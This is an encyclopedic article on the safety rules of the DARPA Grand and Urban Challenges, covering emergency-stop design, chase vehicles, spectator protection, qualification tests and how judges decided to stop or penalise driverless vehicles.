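# Safety rules of the DARPA Challenges: emergency stops, chase vehicles and race incidents

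## The three races and the people who could be hit

The DARPA Challenges were three competitions for full-size vehicles that drove themselves with nobody aboard. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, held the first two in the Mojave Desert in 2004 and 2005 as the Grand Challenge. The third, the Urban Challenge of 2007, was held on the streets of a disused air base, where the robots had to drive in traffic. Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it used prizes to reach inventors outside the existing research community. It offered $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005. In 2007 it paid $2 million to the winner and smaller sums to second and third place.

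Universities, companies, off-road racing shops and a few high school students entered. According to Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004), an eyewitness report on the first race, most teams started from a commercial vehicle such as a pickup, a Hummer or an all-terrain vehicle. They added machinery to work the steering, throttle and brakes, along with sensors and computers to decide where to go. Most of the robots therefore weighed about as much as ordinary cars and trucks. One, TerraMax, was a military truck made by Oshkosh.

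| Race | Date | Place | Course length | Starters | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge 2004 | March 13, 2004 | Near Barstow, California, toward Primm, Nevada | 142 miles | 15 | None (best run about 7 miles) |
| Grand Challenge 2005 | October 8, 2005 | Desert around Primm, Nevada | 132 miles | 23 | 5 |
| Urban Challenge 2007 | November 3, 2007 | Former George Air Force Base, Victorville, California | About 55 miles on average | 11 | 6 |

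DARPA counts 15 starters in 2004, but two teams withdrew at the last minute, so Scientific American put the number of robots that attempted the course at 13. Four of the five finishers in 2005 met the ten-hour limit, and the fifth, TerraMax, finished the next day after a night in the desert. In 2007 DARPA gave teams a list of points to visit and the robots chose their own streets, so they drove different distances. The 55-mile average comes from *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, Oren's eyewitness account for a defense news site.

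### What "autonomous" meant

The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* was the first to state the autonomy rule in full. No person or animal could ride in a vehicle, and nobody could drive it by remote control. All the computing had to be on board. On the route, a vehicle could receive navigation signals, such as GPS, and radio commands for the E-stop, the emergency stop that DARPA required on every vehicle. The only other exception was for automatic exchanges with servicing machines at a planned checkpoint. Teams could send the vehicle nothing else, whether by radio, light or sound, and had to remove any remote-control equipment before the start.

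The 2005 rules required full autonomy in both the race and the qualification event, which consisted of inspection and driving tests DARPA held just before the race. The 2007 rules also required the vehicle to drive entirely on its own, with no human driver or remote control.

The main effect on safety was that the engineers who knew a robot best could do nothing once it misbehaved. Often they could not even find out what it was doing, because the 2003 rules also barred vehicles from transmitting data to their teams without DARPA's approval. Route Fifty describes the leader of Caltech's team in 2004 standing beside the course with a cell phone and a walkie-talkie, trying to learn why his vehicle had stopped in the distance. Under the April 2003 rules, DARPA was responsible for operating each vehicle between the departure and arrival lines. DARPA also declined, in the same document, to vouch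 for the safety of any vehicle entered.

### Who was within reach

The people nearest the robots were DARPA's own crews. In all three races, each robot was followed by a chase vehicle carrying staff who could stop the robot by radio. DARPA leased and equipped 30 pickup trucks for this in 2005. Many more people worked along the course. In the last two weeks of the 2005 event, DARPA used more than 200 staff, including law enforcement officers, environmental monitors, tow-truck operators and people who watched the closed route. A group of 150 officials judged the 2007 races, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), and DARPA placed staff throughout the streets to note unsafe driving.

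Reporters and photographers came to get pictures of the robots at close range. The crowd grew from a small one in the bleachers in 2004 to hundreds at the grandstand in 2005 and thousands in 2007. The desert races also put at risk anyone who was out on public land that day. In the Urban Challenge, the people at risk included the drivers of 30 cars that DARPA put on the course to create traffic.

### Closing the desert

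The 2004 race crossed public land managed by the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that issued the race permit. Its closure order, printed in the Federal Register (2004), closed two areas and the entire final route from 6:30 a.m. on race day. The closure was to last 24 hours, or until law enforcement judged the land safe for the public. It also covered the access roads and applied to "all vehicles, animals, and people" except officials, police and emergency vehicles. Spectators could watch only from certain locations, and nobody could stop or park a vehicle. Violators risked a fine or arrest. The order also limited the race to daylight hours.

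Secrecy about the course made this harder. DARPA did not want teams to study the route beforehand, so it planned to announce the final choice at 4:30 a.m., two hours before the start. The order therefore described 17 possible routes. All began in an area set aside for off-road driving, and between them they crossed state highways, followed railway and power-line corridors and passed through small desert towns. A resident who read the notice a week early could not tell which route the robots would take. Safety that morning must have depended heavily on the people guarding the access roads.

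Some of the tightest limits in 2004 were meant to protect the desert tortoise, a threatened species. Bowles (2004), in *Tortoise rules affect robot event*, reported a limit of 25 miles per hour through critical tortoise habitat. Staff also had to trigger the emergency stop on any robot that went more than five feet beyond the edge of an existing road. The five-foot limit also helped protect people standing well back from the road, though that doesn't seem to have been its purpose.

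Under the April 2003 rules, DARPA gave passes only to participants and accredited journalists. Camera crews could expect to film from designated fixed sites along the route or from assigned airspace, or to use DARPA's own video. Team members could watch from designated access points, but from two hours before the start, team members could not take a vehicle onto the route without the chief judge's approval. The rules allowed DARPA to mark the edge of the route with concrete barriers or plastic snow fencing where the edge was unclear and safety was a particular concern.

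### Spectators in 2004 and 2005

The 2003 rules provided for spectator and media areas at a checkpoint roughly 180 miles from the start, but the final course was only 142 miles long, so that plan must have changed. The rules also called for all the robots to start at once, at least 20 meters apart. DARPA instead launched them at five-minute intervals from a chute of concrete barriers, so far fewer robots were moving near the crowd at the start at any one time.

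Route Fifty reports that the 2004 crowd sat in bleachers at the start, with other spectators standing along the course just outside the gates. The first stretch of road curved back behind the staging area. This area offered the best view of the robots but was probably also the most dangerous place to watch, because so many robots failed early, several within a few hundred yards of the gate. The 142 miles of closed desert did little to protect the people at the start, who relied on barriers, distance and the crew in the chase vehicle.

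DARPA again put its crowd beside the start in 2005. Popular Science's *Live Reports from the 2005 Darpa Grand Challenge* (2005), a running diary by two reporters, describes the arrangements most fully. The grandstands stood by the parking lot of Buffalo Bill's casino in Primm, just off the starting line. The robots drove an opening loop and came back past the stands after about eight miles, along a corridor lined with k-rail, a concrete highway barrier. Dozens of journalists watched from a hill behind the k-rail. While the robots were out of sight, spectators could follow every vehicle's position on a large map display in a tent. TechRepublic's *Photos* shows another tent, open to the public, with video from the DARPA trucks and helicopters that followed the robots. At the end of the race people left the bleachers and stood three or four deep at a fence near the finish line.

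The loop let the public see the robots again, but it also meant they passed close to the crowd a second time. On the loop, Caltech's robot ploughed over the k-rail barrier and up the journalists' hill.

DARPA bused reporters to a fenced site 68 miles into the course. When one journalist tried to step outside the fence for a better shot of an approaching robot, an organizer reprimanded him and threatened to revoke his credential. According to Popular Science, the organizer accused him of breaking rules made by the Bureau of Land Management and the State of Nevada. A desert course can still be hard to close off, and the magazine's diary mentions reports of a loose cow on this one. The diary also says the press bus got lost on the way to the site until an officer at a DARPA checkpoint gave directions.

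### Victorville: barriers, and drivers inside them

The final took place in an abandoned housing area on an old air base, which was much easier to close off than open desert. The eight-day qualification event used the same site, and DARPA laid more than four miles of k-rail (concrete barriers) there to create the test courses. Barriers also protected onlookers on race day, when Oren watched robots pass ten feet away at close to the posted limit of 25 miles per hour, with a k-rail between them and the press.

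The public could attend for free, and Oren noted in a follow-up article that spectators came and went all day. They had viewing stands near the finish and an event tent where DARPA showed live footage on giant screens. The agency also broadcast the race over the internet. Journalists had at least one separate zone, overlooking a four-way stop where robots were bound to meet. Whatever their main purpose, the tent and the webcast made the event somewhat safer because spectators could follow the race without going near a street.

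None of this helped the traffic drivers, who had to share the road with the robots because the test was about dealing with human traffic. DARPA instead protected them inside their cars. It fitted 30 Ford Tauruses with safety cages, race seats and fire systems, and hired professional drivers. Each car also carried a radio and a tracking system, so DARPA could see where its drivers were from the command center, where it followed every vehicle. When the center halted the whole course, the human drivers stopped too, as Oren saw during the first round of missions.

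The equipment resembles that of a racing car and likewise protects the driver in a collision. A trained driver in a caged car would probably be safe in a crash at 25 miles per hour. DARPA could not give similar protection to officials on foot, who had only distance and whatever barrier was nearby. With 11 robots, a chase vehicle behind each and 30 traffic cars, more than 50 vehicles were on the streets at once, and nobody had run such an event before. "If anyone tells you he knows what's going to happen, he's lying," DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, said at the start of the day.

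### A route that nobody could promise to keep empty

From the beginning, DARPA intended to clear the route but acknowledged, in section 8.2 of the April 2003 rules, that it could "not guarantee that there will be no non-Challenge traffic, obstacles, or humans" on it. The same section therefore banned brute-force approaches, in which a robot would crush, damage or push aside whatever stood in its way, and required sensors and software that could avoid any obstacle, moving or still.

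DARPA also imposed the ban because it wanted intelligent driving. In the opening section of the rules, it gives the example of a huge vehicle that travels in a straight line and breaks through everything in its path as something it did not want. But the ban directly follows the admission that people might be on the route, which makes its connection to safety clear. A robot built to flatten a bush or a fence could also run over a hiker. Without the ban, a heavy machine with poor sensors might have been a sensible entry, especially as the 2003 rules set no limit on size or weight. The 2005 rules capped weight at 20 tons.

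Banning one type of design could not ensure that the permitted designs worked, however. Larry Jackel, a DARPA program manager who had overseen earlier off-road research, said in the week of the 2004 race that robotic vehicles were easily confused by bushes and fallen logs and treated shallow puddles and tall weeds as serious barriers. Nobody could count on a vehicle that mistook weeds for a barrier to recognize a person. Concrete barriers also offered limited protection. Observers at the 2004 qualification runs remarked on how easily TerraMax could shove them aside.

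Separation also could not protect people whose jobs put them on the robots' side of the barrier. Chase crews had to stay close enough to see the robot they were following, and tow-truck operators had to approach robots that had already failed. In 2005 DARPA halted TerraMax at sunset, about 80 miles into the course, for the safety of the crew behind it. Closing the road could not protect that crew from the truck, so they needed a dependable way to stop it and keep it stopped.

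## The emergency stop: pausing and disabling a driverless vehicle

The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Rules* defines the E-stop's two modes. A pause, which DARPA then called "normal mode", brings the vehicle to a prompt stop under the control of its own computers. All systems stay powered, and the vehicle can drive on once DARPA removes the signal. Disable also stops the vehicle promptly, but it shuts down the engine and as many other systems as necessary, such as the fuel pump and main electrical supply, to turn the vehicle completely off.

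A pause relied on the robot's computers, which might be what had failed. DARPA therefore reserved the disable command for vehicles that had failed to pause or that the judges had disqualified. Disabling a vehicle effectively ended its run, because somebody had to walk up to it to restart it, and the rules disqualified any team whose members touched their robot during the race.

Pause had to be reversible because DARPA had many reasons to stop a robot that was working properly. In Automation Notebook's *Team Mojavaton Tackles DARPA's Latest Urban Challenge* (2007), team leader Jim Crittenden recalls that when his robot caught up with another in the 2005 race, officials would pause the one in front. Officials would have had good reason to hesitate before stopping a robot if every stop had ended its run.

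DARPA preferred that the disable command latch, so that the vehicle would stay off regardless of any later signal. Without a latch, interference or an accidental command could have restarted the vehicle while a tow crew was attaching a chain to it. Teams could add a switch to release the latch, but it had to be on the vehicle.

### From the transmitter to the brakes

DARPA lent each team a transmitter and a receiver. The receiver, mounted on the vehicle, had one output for pause and one for disable, and each could only be on or off. Each team had to connect those outputs to its own throttle, brakes and engine.

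Team Overbot (2003), a California group that converted a six-wheeled all-terrain vehicle, described the pause sequence in its technical paper for DARPA. When the computers received a pause signal, they dropped the throttle to idle and braked hard, keeping some control of the steering until the vehicle stopped. They did the same if the radio signal disappeared, so a robot that drove out of range would stop. When the signal returned, the robot restarted its engine if necessary, scanned its surroundings again, sounded its horn for five seconds and moved off. DARPA asked how long this would take, and the team estimated between 30 seconds and two minutes, because the engine was "surprisingly hard to start."

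Disable bypassed the computers. It cut power to the ignition, the fuel pump, and all the computers and actuators (the motors that worked the controls). It also cut the current to a relay, an electrically operated switch, which then returned to its resting position and connected the battery directly to the brake motor. The motor pressed the brakes until a pressure switch in the hydraulic line cut it off. The motor drove the brakes through a screw that the brake pressure could not turn backward, so they stayed locked without power.

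In *Emergency stop system*, Nagle (2003) noted that the brake motor, relay, pressure switch and circuit breaker had no backups. If the relay lost current, it would apply the brakes, which was the safe way to fail. Nagle worried more about the pressure switch and considered omitting it, so that the motor would push until it stalled. The circuit also needed a live battery to apply the brakes, a weakness that some other teams avoided.

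### The button on the vehicle

DARPA also required a manual E-stop that disabled the vehicle. Anyone standing on any side of the vehicle had to be able to see and reach at least one button or other control. Teams had to label the E-stop in English and Spanish and keep advertising from obscuring the label. A February 2003 draft of the rules said that a person must be able to use it safely "even if the vehicle is moving." By April, DARPA had limited this requirement to a vehicle moving at walking pace.

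The emergency stop button let people near the robot stop it if the radio failed, and it protected anyone handling a robot that had already stopped. Team Overbot fitted three red buttons, one on each side and one at the back. Under its towing instructions, the tow crew had to press one of them before attaching the chains and turning a dashboard switch to release the locked brakes. DARPA also required a clearly marked way to put each vehicle in neutral, so that a disabled robot could be moved if it blocked the ones behind it.

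### Warning sounds and lights

DARPA required warning signals whenever a vehicle was able to move, including while it stood still and computed a path, because a stationary robot might be either broken or working out where to go next. The April 2003 rules called for an intermittent sound of at least 119 decibels at ten feet in front of the vehicle, and flashing amber lights visible from all sides. Both had to run for at least five seconds before the vehicle moved and stop once it had halted after an E-stop. Red lights at the rear came on when the vehicle braked, as on an ordinary car.

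In open air, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a sound of 119 decibels at ten feet would still be about 99 decibels at 100 feet. People would easily hear it at that distance, and at close range it can damage hearing. Team Overbot recommended ear protection near its vehicle, although it gave the required level as 113 decibels.

Under the rule, paused and disabled vehicles were both silent and dark, but DARPA could restart a paused one by radio, leaving anyone who had approached it as little as five seconds to get clear. Team Overbot planned to keep its amber lights flashing during a pause and turn them off only when the robot was disabled. This went against the letter of the rule but was arguably safer, since people nearby could tell which state the robot was in. DARPA's reviewers accepted the team's E-stop description in September 2003.

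### Why DARPA supplied the radio

DARPA first expected teams to build the wireless E-stop themselves. Under the earliest version of the race plan, DARPA's *Administrative Details*, each team would operate its E-stop from its own chase vehicle, which would carry a driver, a team member and a judge. The E-stop needed a "dead man" feature that would stop the robot if it lost radio contact and restart it automatically when contact returned. The February 14, 2003 version kept this arrangement but called the chase vehicle a "safety vehicle".

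A fuller draft of DARPA's *Rules*, prepared for a February 22 conference with prospective entrants, added two requirements. The robot had to stop if it was out of the crew's sight for more than three seconds, and every person in the safety vehicle had to have the stop control within reach. DARPA set no minimum range for the radio. The draft still had only one kind of remote stop, from which the robot could recover. An April version introduced the distinction between pause and disable and made DARPA responsible for supplying and operating the equipment.

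The only reason DARPA gave for the April changes was feedback from potential entrants. They probably disliked the February draft's requirement that each team have a reliable radio link and a second vehicle that met the safety standards of off-road racing. They probably also disliked the three-second limit, which could have repeatedly stopped a working robot on a dusty trail.

A common system probably also suited DARPA, which in April planned to use the E-stop links to start all the robots simultaneously and to halt them together if it had to suspend the race. This would have been much harder with a different homemade radio on each robot. The change also removed a conflict of interest, because the first drafts let a team member press the stop and so rescue the team's robot from a mistake. DARPA had planned to bar any team that did this from winning, but a judge would have had to work out why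 somebody had pressed the button.

Teams had to design their vehicles before they had the equipment. In April DARPA could only promise to send details such as voltages and connectors when they became available. Nagle last revised the Overbot circuit note on October 26. The first E-stop manual listed in Team Overbot's index of its correspondence with DARPA is version 1.1, dated November 7, four months before the race. A page of pictures from DARPA (2003), dated November 8, shows the transmitter, receiver and a separate tracking unit.

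In 2005, DARPA again supplied the equipment, issuing government-owned units to the semifinalists before the qualification event. It told Congress that it used the system to stop the robots, start them from a safe distance and record their travel times. According to Team Overbot's operating notes from that year, the crew was to stand clear and set the transmitter to "run". The rules still included the disable signal in the fall of 2006, when Murray (2006), in *Homework Set #1*, asked Caltech students which subsystems a vehicle had to shut off when it received that signal.

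### How teams built to the rule

The simplest way to make the disable command dependable was to use power to hold the brakes off, so that any loss of power would apply them. Team Caltech's *Technical Paper* (2003) describes an electric actuator that pulled the brake pedal by a cable. Caltech mounted a gas spring, a sealed cylinder of compressed gas that pushes like a metal spring, alongside the actuator. If the actuator lost power, as it would on disable, the spring pressed hard enough to stop the vehicle quickly. A person riding along in tests could still use the pedal, because the cable buckled.

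Austin Robot Technology, a Texas team that worked with the University of Texas, used the same principle on an Isuzu sport utility vehicle. *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* (Stone, Beeson and colleagues, 2007) explains that an electromagnet held the brake cable against the pull of tension coils. The disable signal cut the current to a relay, which released the magnet, and the coils then pulled the brake fully on. The relay also disengaged the throttle and interrupted the ignition. This chain contained no software, so no programming error could prevent the stop, and the brakes would engage even if the vehicle lost all power. This independence from software was especially useful because students were writing much of the team's driving software that spring.

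Engineers from Ford, the parts maker Delphi and other companies entered a Ford F-250 pickup in 2007. Two of them had worked as DARPA volunteers at the 2004 race, where they evaluated the safety of other teams' robots and rode in chase vehicles. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, describe a truck with several independent ways to stop:

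- Ordinary automotive relays connected the E-stop radio to the truck's controls. The team chose them because they were simple and reliable.
- On disable, a relay circuit separate from all the computers applied an electric parking brake taken from a Lincoln sedan. This backed up the main hydraulic brakes.
- The control computer sent a throttle command every 10 milliseconds. If the throttle circuit received no valid command for 83 milliseconds, it set the computer's throttle input to zero. At 25 miles per hour, the truck would have traveled a little under a meter in that time.
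- On pause, the control computer slowed the truck gradually and kept steering it.

A truck that stops steering halfway through a bend can leave the road before it comes to rest. This could happen if a disable cut power to the steering motor, as Team Overbot's did, which is another reason to try a pause first. The throttle timeout kept the engine from continuing to follow the last command if the computer crashed or a wire broke. It only stopped the truck from accelerating, so the team also programmed the control system to trigger an E-stop when it detected a communication fault.

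### What a remote stop could not do

Even when the E-stop worked perfectly, a vehicle needed time and distance to stop. A vehicle moving at speed v travels v × t during a delay of t seconds, then another v²/(2a) while braking at a rate a. The table assumes a one-second delay and braking at 6 meters per second squared, which is firm braking on a good surface. The speeds include the lowest and highest course speeds in the 2005 race, 10 and 40 miles per hour, and the 25-mile-per-hour limit at Victorville.

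| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.5 m | 1.7 m | About 6 m |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 10.4 m | About 22 m |
| 40 mph | 17.9 m | 26.6 m | About 45 m |

One second is optimistic, since in that time a person has to notice the danger and decide to act, and the radio and brakes have to respond. Loose gravel would also lengthen the braking distance. A robot going 40 miles per hour and braking at 3 meters per second squared would need about 71 meters to stop, including the one-second delay.

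Suppose that someone steps onto the route 35 meters ahead of a robot traveling at 40 miles per hour. If the robot detects the person and starts to brake within 0.2 seconds, it stops after about 30 meters. If it does not detect the person and a crew member triggers the brakes by radio one second later, it is still going about 24 miles per hour when it reaches the person, so only the robot's own sensing could prevent a collision at that distance. The crew would also be watching from behind, where dust or the robot could block their view.

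Team Overbot planned to always drive its robot slowly enough to stop within the stretch of ground its laser had measured. The laser's useful range was 45 meters at best, and less on dark surfaces. The team set a top speed of 40 miles per hour.

The robot's own sensing couldn't replace the E-stop. McBride and colleagues guessed from test drives that their 2005 robot could go about 100 miles between significant failures. If failures occur at random at that rate, the chance of completing the 132-mile course without one is about 27 percent. The E-stop was useful mainly for failures that developed over several seconds, such as a robot drifting off its route, and for keeping a robot still while people worked nearby.

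### The same device in later contests

DARPA continued to supply stop equipment for its later competitions. The *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* describes a three-tier emergency stop for the Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore tunnels and caves. DARPA provided the second tier, a wireless receiver that teams had to fit to every mobile platform weighing more than half a kilogram. DARPA's *DTC E Stop Guide* also describes a three-tier system for the Triage Challenge, in which robots help find and assess casualties.

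Student teams build much smaller vehicles for the Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC), but its 2025 rules are stricter than DARPA's in requiring both the stop button and the wireless stop to work through hardware, with no software control. DARPA's April 2003 rules let the robot's computers handle a pause. The IGVC button must be red, at least an inch across and at the center of the rear, between two and four feet above the ground. The wireless stop must work from at least 100 feet away, and judges hold the transmitter during performance events. The 2026 IGVC rules limit vehicles to six feet in height, not counting the emergency stop antenna.

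The 2025 IGVC rules require the button to be "easy to identify and activate safely, even if the vehicle is moving," the same words used in DARPA's first draft. IGVC began in 1993, ten years before DARPA published its rules, so either competition could have borrowed the wording from the other.

The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) has similar requirements. Its 2026 rules have separate sections on a wireless emergency stop, a stop unit mounted on the vehicle, and warning devices (ELROB, 2025). Some headings, including "Classified Data and Devices", match DARPA's word for word, which suggests a connection but does not establish that ELROB took its rules from DARPA.

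## Qualification tests, chase vehicles and the decision to stop a robot

DARPA would not let a vehicle race until its team had shown that the E-stop worked. The April 2003 rules scheduled this demonstration for March 12, 2004, the day before the first race, as part of a one-day inspection in Fontana, California. Officials would first inspect the parked vehicle for general safety and compare it with the technical paper DARPA had approved. The robot would then drive a short course with minor obstacles. The team also had to demonstrate the stop button and both modes of the radio stop.

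This plan left teams almost no time to fix anything. They were to display their vehicles in Anaheim on March 11, pass the inspection on March 12, haul the vehicles to the start and be ready to leave at about 6:30 the next morning. DARPA also planned to make the driving test much easier than the race, to avoid damaging vehicles the day before. A robot could pass by stopping on command and following a short path, so officials would learn little about what it might do ten miles into the desert.

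### Longer tests in 2005

DARPA received 195 applications for the 2005 race but could put no more than 25 robots on the route, partly because of the land permit. It chose among the applicants in three stages, which it described in its 2006 report to Congress.

First, 136 teams sent five-minute videos of their vehicles in operation, and at least two technical staff scored each video. DARPA then made site visits to 118 teams in May 2005. Two government employees spent two and a half hours with each team and watched its robot make three runs over a course about 200 meters long, with turns and obstacles. DARPA invited 40 teams based on these visits. It gave nine others until August to improve their vehicles, then invited three of them.

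The 43 semifinalists went on to the qualification event, which lasted eight days and opened with a safety check and an E-stop test. The robots then drove a 2.5-mile course with a narrow cattle gate, a steep hill, a vehicle to pass and a 100-foot tunnel, which tested whether they could keep to their path without GPS signals. Each team had at least three attempts. Twenty-three teams finished the course at least once, and DARPA selected 23 teams for the race.

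DARPA told Congress that teams with high scores at each stage also tended to do well in the race, which it measured by distance and speed. It gave no figures to support this. A robot that stays on its route and avoids obstacles is probably safer too, but none of the tests DARPA described involved a person on the course.

### From 89 applicants to 11 finalists

| Stage | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
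| Applicants | 195 | 89 |
| Site visits | 118 | 53 |
| Semifinalists | 43 | 35 |
| Finalists | 23 | 11 |

The number of site visits in 2007 comes from *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), the winning team's account of its robot. That paper and Electronic Design's *DARPA Chooses Urban Challenge Semifinalists* (September 2007) both report 36 semifinalists. DARPA later reported 35, so one team presumably withdrew before the event.

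DARPA checked the E-stop at an earlier stage of the 2007 contest than it had planned to in 2004. According to Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *2007 Urban Challenge*, a student team's record of its entry, the video due in April had to show the vehicle responding properly to an emergency stop, following a lane and passing a parked car. For the site visit that summer, Princeton laid out a rectangular loop to DARPA's specifications, with a four-way stop at one corner. Auburn University's *Auburn team semifinalists for DARPA Urban Challenge* (2007) says the visits also tested merging and traffic circles, which Princeton does not mention.

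Princeton's car reached the qualification event in poor condition. Brake problems kept it from passing the basic E-stop test until minutes before the time limit. The team then worked around the clock to fit in the driving tests, but the car did not make the final. The E-stop test caught a serious fault in a car that was about to drive among human drivers, but a last-minute pass was weak evidence that the brakes would keep working.

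The driving tests took place in three areas. In area A, robots merged into and out of two-way traffic on a tight circuit, and the human drivers honked to alert officials to aggressive driving. In area B, robots drove a 2.8-mile course, where they steered around parked cars and entered and left a parking space. In area C, robots took their turn at four-way stops and made U-turns at roadblocks.

Teams could repeat a test. The Stanford Racing Team reported that its robot, Junior, had to redo the merging test and drove three clean laps in just over three minutes. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, then declared the run a success.

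### Why DARPA took only 11

DARPA had planned to take the top 20 teams to the final. According to Team UCF, a finalist from Orlando quoted in The Register's *DARPA selects 11 robotic grunts to take driver's license test* (2007), the crowd went quiet on hearing that there would be 11 finalists and that six places were already taken, which left about 15 good teams competing for the other five.

Reporters gave different reasons for the cut to 11 teams. The blog Lemonodor (2007) wrote that DARPA had judged only 11 vehicles safe enough. New Atlas' *Saturday's DARPA Urban Challenge finalists trimmed to 11 teams* said Tether wanted to be sure of a winner, and The Register suggested DARPA wanted to avoid another disappointing race.

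In the announcement, which New Atlas reproduced, Tether said that DARPA had selected the finalists on their performance in the tests, using data that trained scorers had collected. In its later account, DARPA says only that it named the 11 after tallying the scores. Unsafe driving must have cost teams points, since the tests covered merging and intersections. But DARPA did not say in either statement that it excluded the other 24 vehicles because they were too dangerous to race, or explain why it stopped at 11.

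Tether came closest to giving a safety reason when he said it would be "a great shame if one of the robots took out another robot." A smaller field makes that less likely because fewer pairs of robots can meet. Twenty robots make 190 possible pairs, while 11 make 55. DARPA had particular reason to worry about such encounters, because the tests put the robots in traffic with human drivers but not with each other. The announcement described this as the only major difference between the tests and the final.

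### Who watched the robots

DARPA's February 2003 draft rules required each team to supply a chase vehicle, in which a DARPA field judge would ride. The team could use an aircraft if it gave 30 days' notice. A ground vehicle was not allowed to stay ahead of the robot for more than a minute, because the robot might follow it. A judge who lost sight of the robot had to order a stop, and the crew had to obey.

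From April 2003, DARPA itself supplied the chase vehicle and allowed no team members aboard. Its field judges had immediate authority along the route, and the chief judge had final authority. The April rules let one chase vehicle monitor several robots. If a robot did not respond to the E-stop, DARPA also reserved the right to stop it by any means necessary, even if this damaged the robot.

In 2005 DARPA had 30 pickup trucks for 23 robots. To track the robots and keep in contact with the crews, it needed radio equipment at four hilltop sites spread over 500 square miles. Forty people worked in the command center beside the start and finish, and they could see where all the robots were. The crew in each chase vehicle could see the ground around one robot. Either group could stop a robot if they saw danger developing.

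The system depended on people who must have been tired. DARPA told Congress that the last two weeks of preparation and racing required 18-hour workdays.

In 2005, DARPA started the robots five minutes apart, with the best performers from the qualification event first. This reduced how often a fast robot would come up behind a slow one. Because of its size and weight, TerraMax started later than its score warranted.

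The 2007 course was smaller but much busier. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues explain in *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened* that each robot had its own chase vehicle, whose driver decided when to pause the robot and, in extreme cases, disable it. Safety officials around the course noted bad driving, which counted toward a team's score. Only the command center could halt all the robots at once.

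DARPA announced that people could intervene only for safety once a robot had left its starting chute. In practice, officials seem to have had more discretion. DARPA reports that officials removed Team UCF's car from the race after it pulled off the road into a carport, where it was unlikely to endanger traffic.

### What a stop cost a team

The cost of a stop depended on why an official had ordered it. The April 2003 rules distinguished these cases:

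| Situation | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|
| Danger that is not the robot's fault | Continues, with the time credited back |
| Judge loses sight of the robot or the radio link | Continues, with the time credited back |
| An immobile robot blocks a narrow route | Waits, with the time credited back |
| A slower robot is still moving ahead on a narrow route | Waits, with no credit |
| Stop to prevent the robot's own misbehavior | Disqualified |

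A team's corrected time was its elapsed time minus these credits, and it had to be ten hours or less to win the prize.

Suppose a robot crosses the finish line 10 hours and 20 minutes after its start signal. Officials paused it for 10 minutes while they cleared a stray car from the route, and for 8 minutes when the chase crew lost sight of it in dust. It also waited 7 minutes behind a broken-down robot and lost 6 minutes behind a slow one. The first three delays earn credit, so its corrected time is 10:20 minus 25 minutes, or 9 hours and 55 minutes, which makes it eligible to win.

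Suppose a second robot is on course to finish in nine hours when it drifts toward the edge of a bridge. The judge pauses it for two seconds. DARPA disqualifies it and stops timing it, because disqualification was the only penalty in the April rules.

DARPA added the credit for lost contact in April. Under the February draft, the 8 minutes the first robot spent in the dust would have counted, and its corrected time of 10:03 would have exceeded a ten-hour limit. The February rule gave teams a reason to build a good radio link. DARPA did not explain the change, but it made sense once DARPA supplied the radio, because the old rule would have punished teams for faults in DARPA's equipment.

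The rules favored robots that stopped themselves when it was unclear whether to continue. A robot lost some time by stopping to look again, but it could lose the race if it continued until a judge intervened. Because of the credits, a team lost nothing if its robot stopped promptly for someone else's emergency.

Judges had a reason to hesitate, because stopping a robot too early could end a year's work over a mistake that the robot was about to correct. If the robot will do harm of size H with probability p, and wrongly ending a good run is a loss of size D, then waiting has an expected loss of p × H and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p) × D. Stopping is therefore better when p is greater than D/(D + H). If the harm would be nine times as bad as wrongly ending the run, the judge should stop the robot once the chance of harm exceeds 10 percent. If only the robot is at risk and the two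 losses are about equal, the judge should wait until the chance of harm is about 50 percent.

When a person is in danger, H is so large that a judge should stop the robot at almost any sign of trouble. The rule would delay stops more when only property or the robot itself was at risk. If a pause doesn't put the team at a disadvantage, D is close to zero and the judge has little reason to wait, whatever is at risk. DARPA could have made more decisions this easy by letting judges stop a robot first and decide later whether it had done anything that deserved a penalty.

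The rules also left some questions of fault to the judges. If a hiker stepped onto the route and the robot did not slow down, the judge could blame the hiker and credit the time, or blame the robot and disqualify it. The chief judge could also grant credit whenever a robot had behaved reasonably but been unfairly disadvantaged, but a field judge with a second to decide could not know how the chief judge would rule.

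By 2007 DARPA was treating driving faults less harshly. Fletcher and colleagues report that DARPA converted errors and dangerous driving into time penalties. During the race, officials paused Ben, the University of Pennsylvania's car, as it was merging into another robot. Ben was still racing nearly four hours later. The April 2003 wording of the rules would probably have ended its run, so a judge in 2007 could stop a robot with less fear of being unfair.

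### Pausing robots to let others pass

Ben's near miss began when DARPA paused Knight Rider, Team UCF's slower car, on a two-lane stretch so that Ben, which had caught up with it, could pass. Officials had used the same method in the desert two years earlier.

They needed a method like this because starting the robots five minutes apart did not keep them separated for long. If one robot averages 15 miles per hour and the next averages 19, the first has a lead of 1.25 miles when the second starts. The second closes the gap at 4 miles per hour and catches up in about 19 minutes.

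The April 2003 rules had a different plan for narrow stretches. A robot stuck behind a slower one had to wait until there was room to pass, and officials would pause the robot behind only if the one ahead had stopped moving. Pausing the slower robot instead delayed the faster one less. It also made passing much simpler because the robot in front became "yet another stationary object," as Team Mojavaton's leader Jim Crittenden told Automation Notebook. Few of the desert robots had probably had much practice overtaking moving objects.

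The robot in front did not have to lose time when it was paused, because DARPA subtracted pauses from each robot's total time, according to the encyclopedia article *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*. Pausing still carried some risk, since the robot might not start again. Under the April 2003 rules, officials could push aside a robot that was in the way and had not moved within ten minutes of the signal to resume, which put it out of the race.

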